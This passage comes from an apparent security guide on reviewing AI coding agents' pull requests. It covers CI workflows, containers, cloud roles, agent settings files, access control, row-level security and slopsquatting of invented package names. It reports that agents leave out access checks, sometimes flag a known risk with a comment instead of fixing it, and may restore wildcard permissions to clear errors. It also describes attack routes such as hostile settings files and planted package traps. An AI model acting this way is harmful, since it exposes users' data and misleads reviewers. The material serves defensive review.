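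With `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the main branch and gives the job the project's secrets and its usual token, even when the pull request comes from a fork. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is safe for tasks such as adding labels, because no code from the fork runs. It becomes dangerous when the workflow fetches and runs the fork's code. In GitHub's example, one step checks out the pull request and the next runs `make test`. The attacker can edit the file that defines `make test`, and so can run commands with the project's secrets just by opening a pull request. Installing packages or building the code has the same effect. Workflows that start on `issue_comment` or `workflow_run` are vulnerable in the same way.

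An agent could easily introduce this flaw while fixing an error. The shop's comment step will fail on pull requests from forks because those runs get a read-only token. Changing `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` removes the error. The diff shows only one changed word, so the reviewer has to read the rest of the workflow to see whether any later step runs the fork's code.

GitHub added several protections in 2026, and each has an opt-out that a reviewer can search for. Since June, the standard checkout action has refused to fetch a fork's code in these workflows unless the step sets `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout: true`. GitHub (2026) says it chose this name so that reviewers would spot it easily. The protection doesn't cover code that a workflow downloads by other means, such as `git fetch`. Also since June, runs started by outsiders can only read the main branch's cache, unless the workflow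 sets a `cache-mode` that allows writing (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Before this change, such a run could put a tampered file into the shared cache, and a trusted workflow would later load it.

From 2 December 2026, GitHub will also block `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories that have no event policy of their own. Until then, the default policy only records which runs it would block. In a March roadmap, GitHub (2026) described central rules that control who may start workflows and which events may trigger them, and that can name agents such as Copilot. These rules have an advantage over restrictions in the workflow file because a pull request can't edit them.

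### What build results and merge times show about these changes

Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, measured how well agents' CI changes work, using AIDev's curated pull requests. The 2,383 pull requests that changed CI files had a merge rate of 67.77%, against 71.80% for the other 31,197. Across 99,930 workflow runs, builds succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request changed a GitHub workflow and 74.87% of the time when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.138). Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code, and suggests that most may not need extra scrutiny.

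That conclusion applies to whether the workflows run, not whether they are safe. A job with `write-all` passes at least as often as a job with exactly the rights it needs, because only missing rights cause errors. The build success rate would be no lower if the agents had widened the token's permissions in all 2,383 pull requests. The pull request also changes the workflow used to test it, which Soualhi and Suleiman call a circular verification failure. For example, a pull request that removes a failing test from the workflow will pass. Detecting excess rights requires a permissions check that the pull request can't disable.

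Merge rates depend heavily on the agent, so they don't show how carefully people reviewed the changes. Pull requests from Copilot and Devin merged more often when they changed CI files (58.67% against 40.92% for Copilot, 63.37% against 52.52% for Devin), while Codex's merged less often (77.01% against 82.89%). The four-point gap in the pooled figures may therefore partly reflect which agents edit CI files most.

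Agents rarely edit CI configuration files, which account for 7,817 of the 711,923 file changes in Ghaleb's paper, or about 1.1%. The abstract gives the figure as 3.25%, but that is the share for all files in YAML, a text format that many tools use for settings.

Soualhi and Suleiman tried to isolate the effect of changing application code and deployment infrastructure in the same pull request. They paired each mixed pull request with one by the same agent that changed only application code. The two had to match on the part of the codebase, the language family and whether they touched tests, and have a similar number of application files. About 30% of the mixed pull requests in AIDev and a third of those in a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M, were excluded because they had no close match.

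| | AIDev | MOSAIC-3M |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 687 | 80 |
| Median time to merge, application code only | 3.47 hours | 2.93 hours |
| Median time to merge, mixed | 16.60 hours | 2.21 hours |
| Time to merge as a multiple of the application-only time, after adjustment (95% interval) | 3.24 (2.55 to 4.12) | 0.79 (0.38 to 1.67) |
| Median for mixed changes merged without visible review | 0.43 hours | 0.51 hours |
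| Median for mixed changes that people reviewed | 49.80 hours | 15.59 hours |

In AIDev, median merge times differed by 13.13 hours. But the median difference within pairs was 0.84 hours, so in half the pairs the mixed pull request merged sooner than its match or at most about 50 minutes later. The large gap comes from much longer waits in some of the other pairs. CI files had the strongest association with delay, at 3.83 times the merge time, followed by cloud definitions at 2.73 times. Container files and scripts had no statistically significant effect. MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay, though 80 pairs are too few to rule one out.

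Soualhi and Suleiman present the delay as a causal effect, which is right only if the paired pull requests differed in nothing else that affects merging. They couldn't match the pairs by purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They also included only merged pull requests, which leaves out any that reviewers rejected for excessive permissions. A long wait isn't good evidence of a security inspection either, since people may have spent the time repairing a broken build.

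The lower review rate for agent pull requests from outside contributors is more worrying. Their odds of being reviewed were 63.7% lower than for pull requests from humans, after adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity. The unadjusted rates give almost the same odds ratio, so these factors explain very little of the gap. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that projects turn off automatic merging for workflow, Terraform and Kubernetes files and require approval from someone other than the author.

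### Containers that run as root

A container packages a program with its own file system. Its main process runs as root, the administrator account, unless the Dockerfile, the base image or the container's startup settings specify another user. Tests pass either way, because root can do everything an ordinary user can.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which examines the security of research software, describes a container that runs a browser to visit outside websites. Its Dockerfile has no `USER` line, and the instructions give it a writable folder on the host machine. If a web page exploits a bug in the browser, the attacker's code can reach the host's files through that folder. The missing `USER` line makes such a break-in much worse because the code runs as root inside the container.

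The shop has a similar weakness, since its new PDF package processes names and addresses that customers typed in. The agent probably removed `USER node` because only root can install fonts. The Dockerfile can become root for the installation and then switch back:

```dockerfile
USER root
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y fonts-dejavu
USER node
```

The reviewer builds both versions and runs `docker image inspect --format '{{.Config.User}}'` on each image. The command prints `node` for the old image and nothing for the agent's, which means the agent's container runs as root unless a Compose or Kubernetes file sets another user. In a multi-stage Dockerfile, only the user in the final stage counts.

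After the fix, the program may fail because it can't write to a folder that root owns. The `node` user should then get write access to that folder only. The reviewer should also look for `privileged: true`, which removes most of the isolation between a container and its host, and for any mount of the Docker socket, which lets a program control other containers.

### Cloud roles in infrastructure code

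A cloud role is a set of rights that a program receives when it uses a cloud provider's services. With a tool such as Terraform, developers describe a project's roles in text files, and the deployment creates whatever the files describe. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a policy lists the actions it allows and the resources they apply to. An asterisk on its own in place of either list means all actions or all resources.

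Wildcard permissions are common in deployed code. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined serverless applications, in which the provider runs each function on demand, and found at least one wildcard permission in 184 of them (23.3%). Only 52 (6.6%) followed the recommended practice of giving each function its own policy. When functions share a policy, each one gets all the rights that any of them needs. A policy with a wildcard for only actions or only resources still limits access, for example to one storage folder or one action, but a policy that allows all actions on all resources has no such limit.

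**A storage policy cut to one action on one path.** Suppose a later pull request moves the shop's invoices to Amazon's storage service, S3, and gives the download server this policy:

```json
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*" }
```

The server's only task is to read finished invoices from one folder. The policy also allows it to delete files in any of the account's storage buckets, or to make a bucket public. This version allows only the task:

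```json
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-invoices/issued/*" }
```

After this change, S3 replies "access denied" instead of "not found" when the server requests an invoice that doesn't exist, because the role is no longer allowed to list the folder's contents. An agent might respond by restoring the wildcard, but handling the error in the code is enough. The remaining asterisk gives the server access to every customer's invoices, which it needs. The role therefore can't stop one customer from downloading another's invoice, so the application has to check that an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it.

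A scanner may miss a wildcard that a repair leaves in a permissions policy. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined Terraform repairs that language models wrote in response to scanner warnings. All nine repairs for one rule passed every automated check but kept a policy that applied to all resources. The study rates these as critical, though the danger depends on which actions the policy allows. It recommends using a policy simulator or AWS's Access Analyzer to compare effective permissions before and after a repair, which it says current repair tools don't normally do.

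There is little evidence on whether agents write broader cloud roles than people do. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks test whether generated Terraform is valid and works, but not whether it is secure. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared 2,645 matched pairs of agent and human pull requests and found sustainability smells in 10.4% of the agent pull requests and 10.3% of the human ones. Most of these smells were missing settings for where Terraform stores its records, so the result doesn't show whether agents grant broader access.

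Workflows can also take on cloud roles. GitHub recommends doing this through OpenID Connect, a standard that gives a job a short-lived cloud credential in place of a stored key. The workflow then needs `id-token: write`, which only lets the job prove its identity, despite the word "write". The cloud role's trust policy sets which repositories and branches may use the role, so the reviewer has to read that too. If a wildcard in the policy covers every repository in the organisation, a workflow in any of them can take on the role.

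### The agent's own settings

Claude Code reads a project's rules from `.claude/settings.json`, and other agents have similar files. Commands on the `allow` list run without asking the developer. A pull request that adds to this list gives new permissions to the next agent that works in the repository, whoever starts it. Robbes and colleagues note that developers also keep settings outside the project, so the file shows only part of what an agent may do.

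*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a complete settings file meant to let an agent work freely but offline. The file allows every shell command (`Bash(*)`), then denies web searches and the download programs `curl` and `wget`. These denials wouldn't keep the agent offline by themselves, since a short Python script can open a connection without either program. The file also turns on a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach while they run. In a file like this, a one-word change that disables the sandbox can matter more than any edit to the lists of allowed and denied commands.

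*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) searched 2,660 public agent setups for broad permissions. In 67 of them, the settings allowed unrestricted shell access or a command that can run arbitrary code. That is 2.5% of the total, or 12.6% of the 533 with a settings file or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work). A typical example is `Bash(python:*)`, which looks like permission for one program but allows any Python script. In 101 setups, skill files approved broad tool use in advance, and three of these setups also had broad permissions in their settings. The sample favours projects that advertise their agent tools, and the study measured what the files declare, not what agents did.

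The meaning of a rule also depends on the agent. The researchers' scanner had treated any broad permission for `find`, a file-search program, as a way to run arbitrary commands, because `find` can start other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, such a rule doesn't cover using `find` to start other programs, so the researchers withdrew 62 findings. A reviewer who isn't sure what a rule covers should check the documentation for the version in use.

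Even a narrow rule can allow more than its text suggests. A rule that allows `npm test` allows whatever command the project's package.json defines as the test script. If the agent can edit that file without asking, it can run any command. Projects that need a firm limit have to rely on the sandbox and keep valuable credentials off the machine.

Settings files can also redirect an agent's data to another server. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes two samples that changed the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, so that prompts and source code would pass through an unknown company's server. One also turned off error reports and cost warnings. Google's researchers recommend that projects define which agent files they permit and have those files reviewed automatically before merge.

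Opening a branch can also put the reviewer's machine at risk. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a malicious `tasks.json` file in a folder for the Cursor editor. The file was designed to download and run code when someone opened the project. Reviewers should read such files in the browser before opening the branch in an editor or starting an agent in it.

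## Access rules in the application and its database

The shop's cloud role needs access to every invoice, so the application or its database must stop customers from downloading each other's. If an agent leaves out that rule, no line of the diff will look wrong.

### Missing checks on routes and records

The invoice pull request adds this route, the code that the server runs when someone requests an address such as `/invoices/1001`:

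```js
router.get('/invoices/:number', async (req, res) => {
  const invoice = await db.invoice.findFirst({
    where: { number: req.params.number }
  })
  res.send(await renderPdf(invoice))
})
```

The shop's old login check covers only addresses that begin with `/account` or `/orders`, so anyone can use the new route without logging in. Adding `/invoices` to that list would keep strangers out, but a logged-in customer could still change 1001 to 1002 and download someone else's invoice. The route never compares the invoice's owner with the person requesting it. The corrected version requires a login and makes the owner part of the query:

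```js
router.get('/invoices/:number', requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const invoice = await db.invoice.findFirst({
    where: { number: req.params.number, customerId: req.user.id }
  })
  if (!invoice) return res.sendStatus(404)
  res.send(await renderPdf(invoice))
})
```

The server now never loads another customer's invoice, so later code can't leak it. The reviewer should confirm that `req.user.id` comes from the login session, because a customer can put any ID in the request. Long random invoice numbers would be harder to guess, but they don't replace the ownership check, because people forward links.

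Language models can write this kind of check once it has been identified as missing. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a patch by Gemini 3.5 Flash that checks an appointment's owner directly in the SQL query and worked better than the official patch.

An agent may also add a check to only part of an application. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a check for API keys and applied it to a new group of routes but left eleven older routes open. When a pull request adds a check, the reviewer should list the routes it doesn't cover. Hiding a button in the browser doesn't count as a check, because an attacker can send the request without the button.

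### Tables that the browser can reach

Some applications have no server code of their own between the browser and the database. Supabase, for example, hosts PostgreSQL databases that browsers can query directly over the web. The browser identifies the application with a public key, which anyone can copy from the site. This is safe only if the database decides which rows each user may read or write, which PostgreSQL does with row-level security. If a table lacks row-level security, a visitor may be able to edit a request and receive every row.

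Lovable, a service that builds applications from written instructions, produced many sites with this design. On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer found that he could extract the email addresses of about 500 users from Linkable, a site built with Lovable, by changing a request. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a follow-up scan of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase. A script visited each project's homepage, recorded its requests to outside services and tried to change each request to retrieve all the data. It found 303 endpoints with inadequate row-level security across 170 of the projects (10.3%).

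The true share could be higher or lower. The script didn't log in or look beyond the homepages, so it probably missed some exposed tables. But some of the tables it found may have been public on purpose, and Palmer doesn't explain how he excluded those. He also worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. The public record of the flaw, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. It also notes that Lovable disputes the entry because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. This objection doesn't deny that the data was exposed.

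When Palmer tested Linkable again on 24 May, the rules seemed to work for logged-in users. But when he removed the authorization header, the part of the request that identifies the user, the database treated him as an anonymous visitor and gave him full access. He could add a record marked "paid" without paying. Lovable had introduced a security scanner in April, but it checked only whether a table had a policy, not whether the policy was correct.

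### Row-level security step by step

Suppose the shop moves its invoices to Supabase and lets the browser read them directly. The access rules will usually arrive in a schema migration. Row-level security is off by default in PostgreSQL, so the migration first has to turn it on for the table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
```

Supabase's table editor enables row-level security automatically, but tables created with SQL, as in a migration, need the `ALTER TABLE ... ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` command. Without it, policies have no effect, so a migration can contain detailed policies that don't restrict access. Turning row-level security off later leaves the policies in place, which may mislead a reviewer who reads only the policies. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a table with row-level security enabled but no policies returns no rows to ordinary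 users.

**The read condition**

A policy's `USING` condition decides which existing rows a user can see. PostgreSQL evaluates it for each row and silently leaves out any row for which it isn't true. This policy looks restrictive but admits everyone:

```sql
CREATE POLICY "Customers can view their own invoices"
ON invoices FOR SELECT
USING (true);
```

The name is only a label, and the condition `true` holds for every row. The policy also doesn't name a role, so it applies to all of them, including anonymous visitors. The corrected version limits it to logged-in users and compares each row's owner with the user's ID, which Supabase provides through `auth.uid()`:

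```sql
DROP POLICY "Customers can view their own invoices" ON invoices;

CREATE POLICY "Customers can view their own invoices"
ON invoices FOR SELECT TO authenticated
USING ((SELECT auth.uid()) = customer_id);
```

The `DROP` line matters as much as the new condition. As PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* explains, policies are permissive by default, and a row is visible if any one of the permissive policies allows it. If an agent adds the correct policy under a new name and leaves the old one in place, every invoice stays public. The diff would then show only the correct policy, so the reviewer has to look at all the policies on the table. This query lists them:

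```sql
SELECT policyname, permissive, roles, cmd, qual, with_check
FROM pg_policies WHERE tablename = 'invoices';
```

**The write condition**

The `WITH CHECK` condition applies to the new version of a row, after an insert or an update. Customers have no reason to write to the invoice table, so it needs no write policy. They do need to add delivery addresses:

```sql
CREATE POLICY "Customers can add their own addresses"
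ON addresses FOR INSERT TO authenticated
WITH CHECK ((SELECT auth.uid()) = customer_id);
```

With `WITH CHECK (true)`, a customer could add her own address to someone else's account and perhaps receive that person's next parcel. An update policy can have both conditions. `USING` determines which rows a user may change, and `WITH CHECK` limits what the updated rows may contain. If an update policy has no `WITH CHECK`, PostgreSQL applies the `USING` condition to the updated rows as well.

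These rules cover whole rows. A customer allowed to update her own order could also set its payment status to "paid" unless the database limits which columns she can change. PostgreSQL can set this limit with a command such as `GRANT UPDATE (delivery_note)`, as long as the role doesn't already have permission to update the whole table. Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) recommends putting sensitive and non-sensitive data in separate tables, which is easier to review.

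**Roles that bypass the rules**

Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute can read and change every row, regardless of the row-level security policies. The table's owner can too, unless someone has run `ALTER TABLE invoices FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. Many server applications connect to the database as the owner because they use the same account to run migrations, so turning on row-level security alone doesn't restrict them. Supabase's secret service key also bypasses the policies, so it must never appear in code sent to the browser.

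Views and functions can also bypass the access rules. A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. By default it reads the underlying tables with its owner's rights, so a view of the invoices could show all of them to anyone allowed to query it. Creating the view with `security_invoker` makes it use the rights of whoever queries it instead. A function marked `SECURITY DEFINER` also runs with its owner's rights, so the reviewer should read it as carefully as a server route. One of the exposed addresses in Palmer's scan called a database function named `get_gemini_api_key`.

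### How often agents leave the rules out

DryRun Security's test found problems in 26 of 30 pull requests and shows how these flaws build up from one pull request to the next. Help Net Security reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each built an application for tracking children's allergies and a browser game. The prompts gave no security guidance. DryRun's tool reported 143 issues across 38 scans.

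All three agents produced broken access control in both applications, mainly sensitive or destructive operations that didn't require a login. Every finished game also lacked a login check on its WebSocket, a connection that stays open for live updates. The agents had written a working check for ordinary requests but hadn't connected it to the WebSocket. In Claude Code's game, a destructive route without a login check remained from the first pull request to the end of the project.

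The total of 143 probably counts some flaws more than once, because DryRun scanned each pull request and then the finished code. The final scans found 53 issues across the six applications. Some of these may have been there from the start, since the initial scan of the allergy app found nine.

The test shows that agents from three companies can leave out the same checks when nobody asks for them. It can't show how often this happens in established projects, whether people would have done better on the same tasks, or whether security instructions would have helped, because no prompt included any. Two applications per agent are too few to rank the agents. Help Net Security mentions no independent check of the vendor's findings.

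Deng and colleagues provide stronger evidence that such flaws reach real users. They took a random sample of 200 publicly deployed web applications written almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable. AI auditors searched the code, and two researchers then confirmed each flaw by examining the code and the live site. Broken access control was the most common category, with 339 of the 1,186 confirmed flaws, and it affected 64% of the applications. The researchers rated 268 of these flaws (79%) as high or critical severity. But the study has no comparison group of human-written applications, and most of the projects were built within a few weeks, so the 64% figure can't be applied to pull requests in a mature project.

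The newest models still leave out access rules in most benchmark tasks. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six models 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded. In the 24 access-control scenarios, 91.7% of attempts produced working code, but only 18.3% produced working code that was also secure.

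| Weakness | Scenarios | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ownership check (user-controlled key) | 7 | 98.4% | 19.8% |
| Incorrect authorization | 9 | 95.7% | 20.4% |
| Missing authorization | 1 | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| All access control, including types not listed | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |

GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on the access control tasks, at 25%, followed by Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 at 19%, Qwen3.8-Max at 18%, Kimi-K3 at 15% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 12%. Each model attempted only 72 of these tasks, so differences between adjacent scores are weak evidence that one model is better than the next.

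These rates don't mean that four fifths of ordinary agent changes have an access flaw, because every scenario comes from code in which developers had already made the mistake, and the selection favoured difficult cases. The instructions also didn't state who should have access, so a person given the same text might leave out the check too. But many real tasks omit this information as well, including the request to let the shop's customers download their invoices.

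The software framework may matter as much for security as the model. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Codex (GPT-5.4) build the same web app and ran 33 exploit tests on the results. They conclude that the headline scores mostly reflect the framework. The study covered only 12 sessions, so it is a weak basis for comparing agents, but it suggests that a framework that denies access by default could prevent some omissions whichever agent writes the code.

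### Whether security instructions help

Wu and colleagues reran four models with one sentence added to the prompt, asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. Across all types of weakness, the share of code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved, from 18.0% to 19.1%. A general reminder is clearly worth including, but most of the code still didn't work, wasn't secure, or both.

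Deng and colleagues tested different wording by having agents repeat the tasks that had produced 70 of their flaws. Each setting had 210 runs.

| Change from the baseline | Runs that reintroduced the flaw |
|---|---|
| None (short prompt, GPT-5.6-Terra) | 25.7% |
| Asked for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Added a set of security instructions (a skill) | 11.9% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
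| Used the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The detailed prompts did worst, apparently because the agents followed them more literally and relied less on their own judgment about security. A developer who specifies the design closely should specify the access rules too. The experiment counted only the original flaw or a similar one, so it doesn't show whether the agents introduced other flaws.

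Neither study reports the effect on access control separately. Wu and colleagues found that the reminder did little to reduce weaknesses that depend on which data to withhold, and some access rules may be similar. A specific instruction, such as "a customer may download only her own invoices", would at least give the agent the missing rule, though neither experiment tested such an instruction.

In 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a flaw, the agent explicitly recognised the risk, often adding a warning or comment instead of fixing it. Reviewers can therefore look for such flaws by searching the pull request's description and new comments for phrases such as "for now", "demo" and "add authorization".

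### Why pattern scanners miss an absent rule

A pattern-matching scanner looks for code known to be dangerous, such as a command that runs whatever a user types. The agent's invoice route contains nothing like that, and its code would be correct for a public product page. It is flawed only because invoices are private, a rule that might not be written anywhere in the project.

A team can catch forgotten login checks by writing a pattern that flags routes without `requireLogin`. The pattern will also flag the login page and the product list, which have to stay public, and it will miss a route that requires a login but never compares the record's owner with the logged-in user. A check may also exist in the code without ever running. Security experts who examined failed attempts in Wu and colleagues' benchmark found that GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote checks that no other code called. A text search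 would find such a check, which could make the route look protected.

More specialised tools can infer a missing access rule from the rest of the application. If eleven routes check that the user owns the record and a twelfth doesn't, the twelfth is suspicious. *ABSENTIA* (2026) is one of several research projects on detecting broken access control. Comparing routes doesn't help when the agent has omitted the same check everywhere, or when a route is the first to handle a new kind of record, so someone who knows the business still has to specify who may do what.

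### The access table and the two-account test

The inspection starts with a table showing which roles may perform which operations. The developer should fill it in from the shop's requirements, because a table based on the agent's code would repeat the agent's mistakes. Anna and Ben are two test customers.

| Operation | Visitor | Anna, on her own invoice | Anna, on Ben's invoice | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
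| Download | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| See in a list | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Create | No | No | No | Yes |
| Change the amount or payment status | No | No | No | Yes |
| Delete | No | No | No | No |

The reviewer then lists every route, table, view and database function that can perform each operation. An invoice may be available as a PDF, in a search result and in a spreadsheet export, and each needs its own check. If the pull request adds anything that doesn't fit a row of the table, the developer needs to decide how to handle it.

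The two-account test checks the most commonly forgotten column, in which one customer requests another's record. In a test copy of the shop, the reviewer gives Anna invoice 1001 and Ben invoice 1002, then logs in as Anna and requests both. An automated version is short:

```js
test("Anna can download only her own invoice", async () => {
  const anna = await logIn('anna@example.com')
  const ben = await logIn('ben@example.com')
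  expect((await anna.get('/invoices/1001')).status).toBe(200)
  expect((await ben.get('/invoices/1002')).status).toBe(200)
  expect((await anna.get('/invoices/1002')).status).toBe(404)
})
```

The two successful requests are necessary because a broken route that refuses everyone would also return an error for Ben's invoice. The reviewer should repeat the test for every "No" in the table, including changes and deletions, and then send the requests again without logging in. On Linkable, only a request without a login would have revealed the remaining hole.

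If the browser reads the database directly, the test has to use the same web address and public key as the browser. A query from the database's administration console may run as a superuser or the table's owner, and so return every row even when the policies are correct. Row-level security hides forbidden rows without reporting an error, so Anna's request for Ben's invoice should succeed and return an empty list. After attempting a forbidden change or deletion, the reviewer should use an administrator account to confirm that Ben's record still exists and is unchanged.

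## New packages: whether they exist, are needed and can be trusted

Anyone who runs the two-account test also runs the new PDF package, because the invoice route loads it. The diff shows only the package's name and version, on one line of package.json. The code is in a registry, a public store from which package tools download, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Almost anyone can publish there, so a reviewer should ask five questions about any package new to the project.

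| Question | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the name exist? | `npm view NAME` | An attacker may have registered a name that a model invented |
| Is it the intended package? | The install instructions on the tool's official site | A lookalike can copy the real package's description |
| Who publishes it, and since when? | `npm view NAME maintainers time` | Attackers can take over an old package or slowly build up a new one |
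| Does it run code on installation? | `npm view NAME@VERSION scripts` | The harmful code may run later, or belong to another package that this one needs |
| Could existing code do the job? | The manifest and the language's built-in functions | A home-made replacement can have flaws of its own |

The `npm view` command only reads the registry's records, so it is safe to use on a suspicious package. Without a version number, it describes the latest version, which may not be the one the agent installed.

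### How often agents add a package

Few agent pull requests seem to need this inspection. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) searched 26,760 of AIDev's curated pull requests for new imports and new manifest entries. While 29.5% imported a library, counting those built into the language, only 345 (1.3%) added a dependency. Those 345 added 2,128 entries, an average of about six each, partly because some created whole new projects. 75.0% of the entries stated a version, counting loose ranges such as `>=1.0`.

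The 1.3% figure may be too low. For JavaScript and TypeScript, the method found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 pull requests, and those 9 added more than ten packages each on average. When an agent adds one line to an existing package.json, the diff may not show whether the line belongs to the list of dependencies or to another setting. The method may therefore have caught mainly newly created files. Twist and Zhang checked 100 diffs per language by hand, a sample that could easily miss a problem with such rare changes.

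*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a study by Singla and colleagues of 117,062 dependency changes. This count doesn't conflict with the earlier figure, which is a share of pull requests, because a single pull request can change dozens of dependencies. The study also covers seven package ecosystems and includes changes made by people, and its count probably includes new versions of packages that a project already had.

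Twist and Zhang found that agents mostly added testing and development tools, a pattern the two researchers consider security-conscious. These tools rarely reach customers, but they run on developers' machines and in the automation service, where many credentials are stored, so a malicious test tool may do as much harm as a malicious PDF package.

### Names that a model invents

A language model writes a package name as it writes any other text, by adding pieces that are likely to follow what came before. It can't check that the package exists unless it has a tool for searching the registry. Package names follow conventions, so a wrong name often looks as natural as a real one. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces one example, react-codeshift, which combines the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Python adds to the confusion because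 the name used in code can differ from the package's name. For instance, `import yaml` loads a package called PyYAML.

Most invented package names do no harm, because the registry returns an error and the agent tries something else. But models tend to invent the same names again for other users, which attackers can exploit. An attacker can put thousands of programming questions to a model, collect the nonexistent package names in its answers, register the ones that recur, and wait for someone to install them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Registration is free, and neither npm nor PyPI reviews a first upload. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) estimates that a large search for such names costs about $1,160 in model fees.

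When another user's agent later produces one of those names, the installation succeeds. The attacker's code can run during installation or when the program first loads the package. If the package also does what its name implies, the tests pass and the agent reports that the task is complete.

An invented package name can also spread through copied instructions. According to Eriksen, react-codeshift first appeared in October 2025 in a commit that added 47 model-written skill files to a public repository. Two of the files contained instructions for agents to run it with `npx`, which downloads and starts a package in one step. The instruction had spread to 237 repositories by 14 January 2026, mostly as direct copies. Eriksen then registered the name with an empty package. After an initial burst from automated scanners, it received one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents following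 the skill files, but download counts can't confirm that.

### Measured rates of invented names

In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues published the best-known study of packages invented by language models. They gave 16 models released by mid-2024 two sets of programming questions, one from Stack Overflow and one written by language models. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

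These rates are out of date, but people still quote them. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) uses the study's overall figure of 19.7%. That figure is close to the average for the open models of 2024, which suggests that it mostly reflects those models.

Churilov put the same questions to five models in April 2026 and later checked the names against the live registries.

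| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

DeepSeek, the open model in this group, is no worse than the others, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed, at least among leading models. The lowest rate of invented names among commercial models has hardly changed from GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the earlier study. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single package under one of those names could reach users of four companies' models.

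Attackers have registered few of the invented names so far. Of 2,282 names, 25 (about 1%) were registered within roughly six months, and Churilov confirmed malware in only one. The contents of 22 others remain unchecked. The models also suggested another 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov counted a name as invented only if it was missing from the registry when the model wrote it, so a name that an attacker had already registered counted as a real package. This gap could matter a great deal for weaker models. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the names they invented already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. A lookup would not show that the model had invented these names.

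TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* reports that agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor invent fewer packages when they can check names against a package registry, but still invent some. Rubino, in *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, gave ten models 30 names that models were known to invent. The models accepted 0% to 87% of the names without a lookup tool and 0% to 3% with one. The second range is probably too low, because Rubino makes the lookup tool and chose names already known to be false. None of these tests measures how often a current agent with registry access installs an invented package during ordinary work.

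### Lookalike names and untrusted registries

A package can exist and still be the wrong one. Bagmar and Saraf planted traps in the setup files of Python projects and asked agents to install everything the projects needed. They tested nine model and harness combinations, including Claude Code, Copilot, Codex and Cursor. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the trap before installing anything. The table shows the combined results for six of the traps.

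| Trap | Runs that passed | Range across the nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling, such as `tranformers` | 268 of 270 | 29 to 30 of 30 |
| Plausible spelling, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 217 of 270 | 2 to 30 of 30 |
| Extra registry that also offers a fake new version of a known package | 55 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| Package from an unknown outside registry | 30 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
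| Extra registry named only inside requirements.txt | 25 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| Package recommended by an error message | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |

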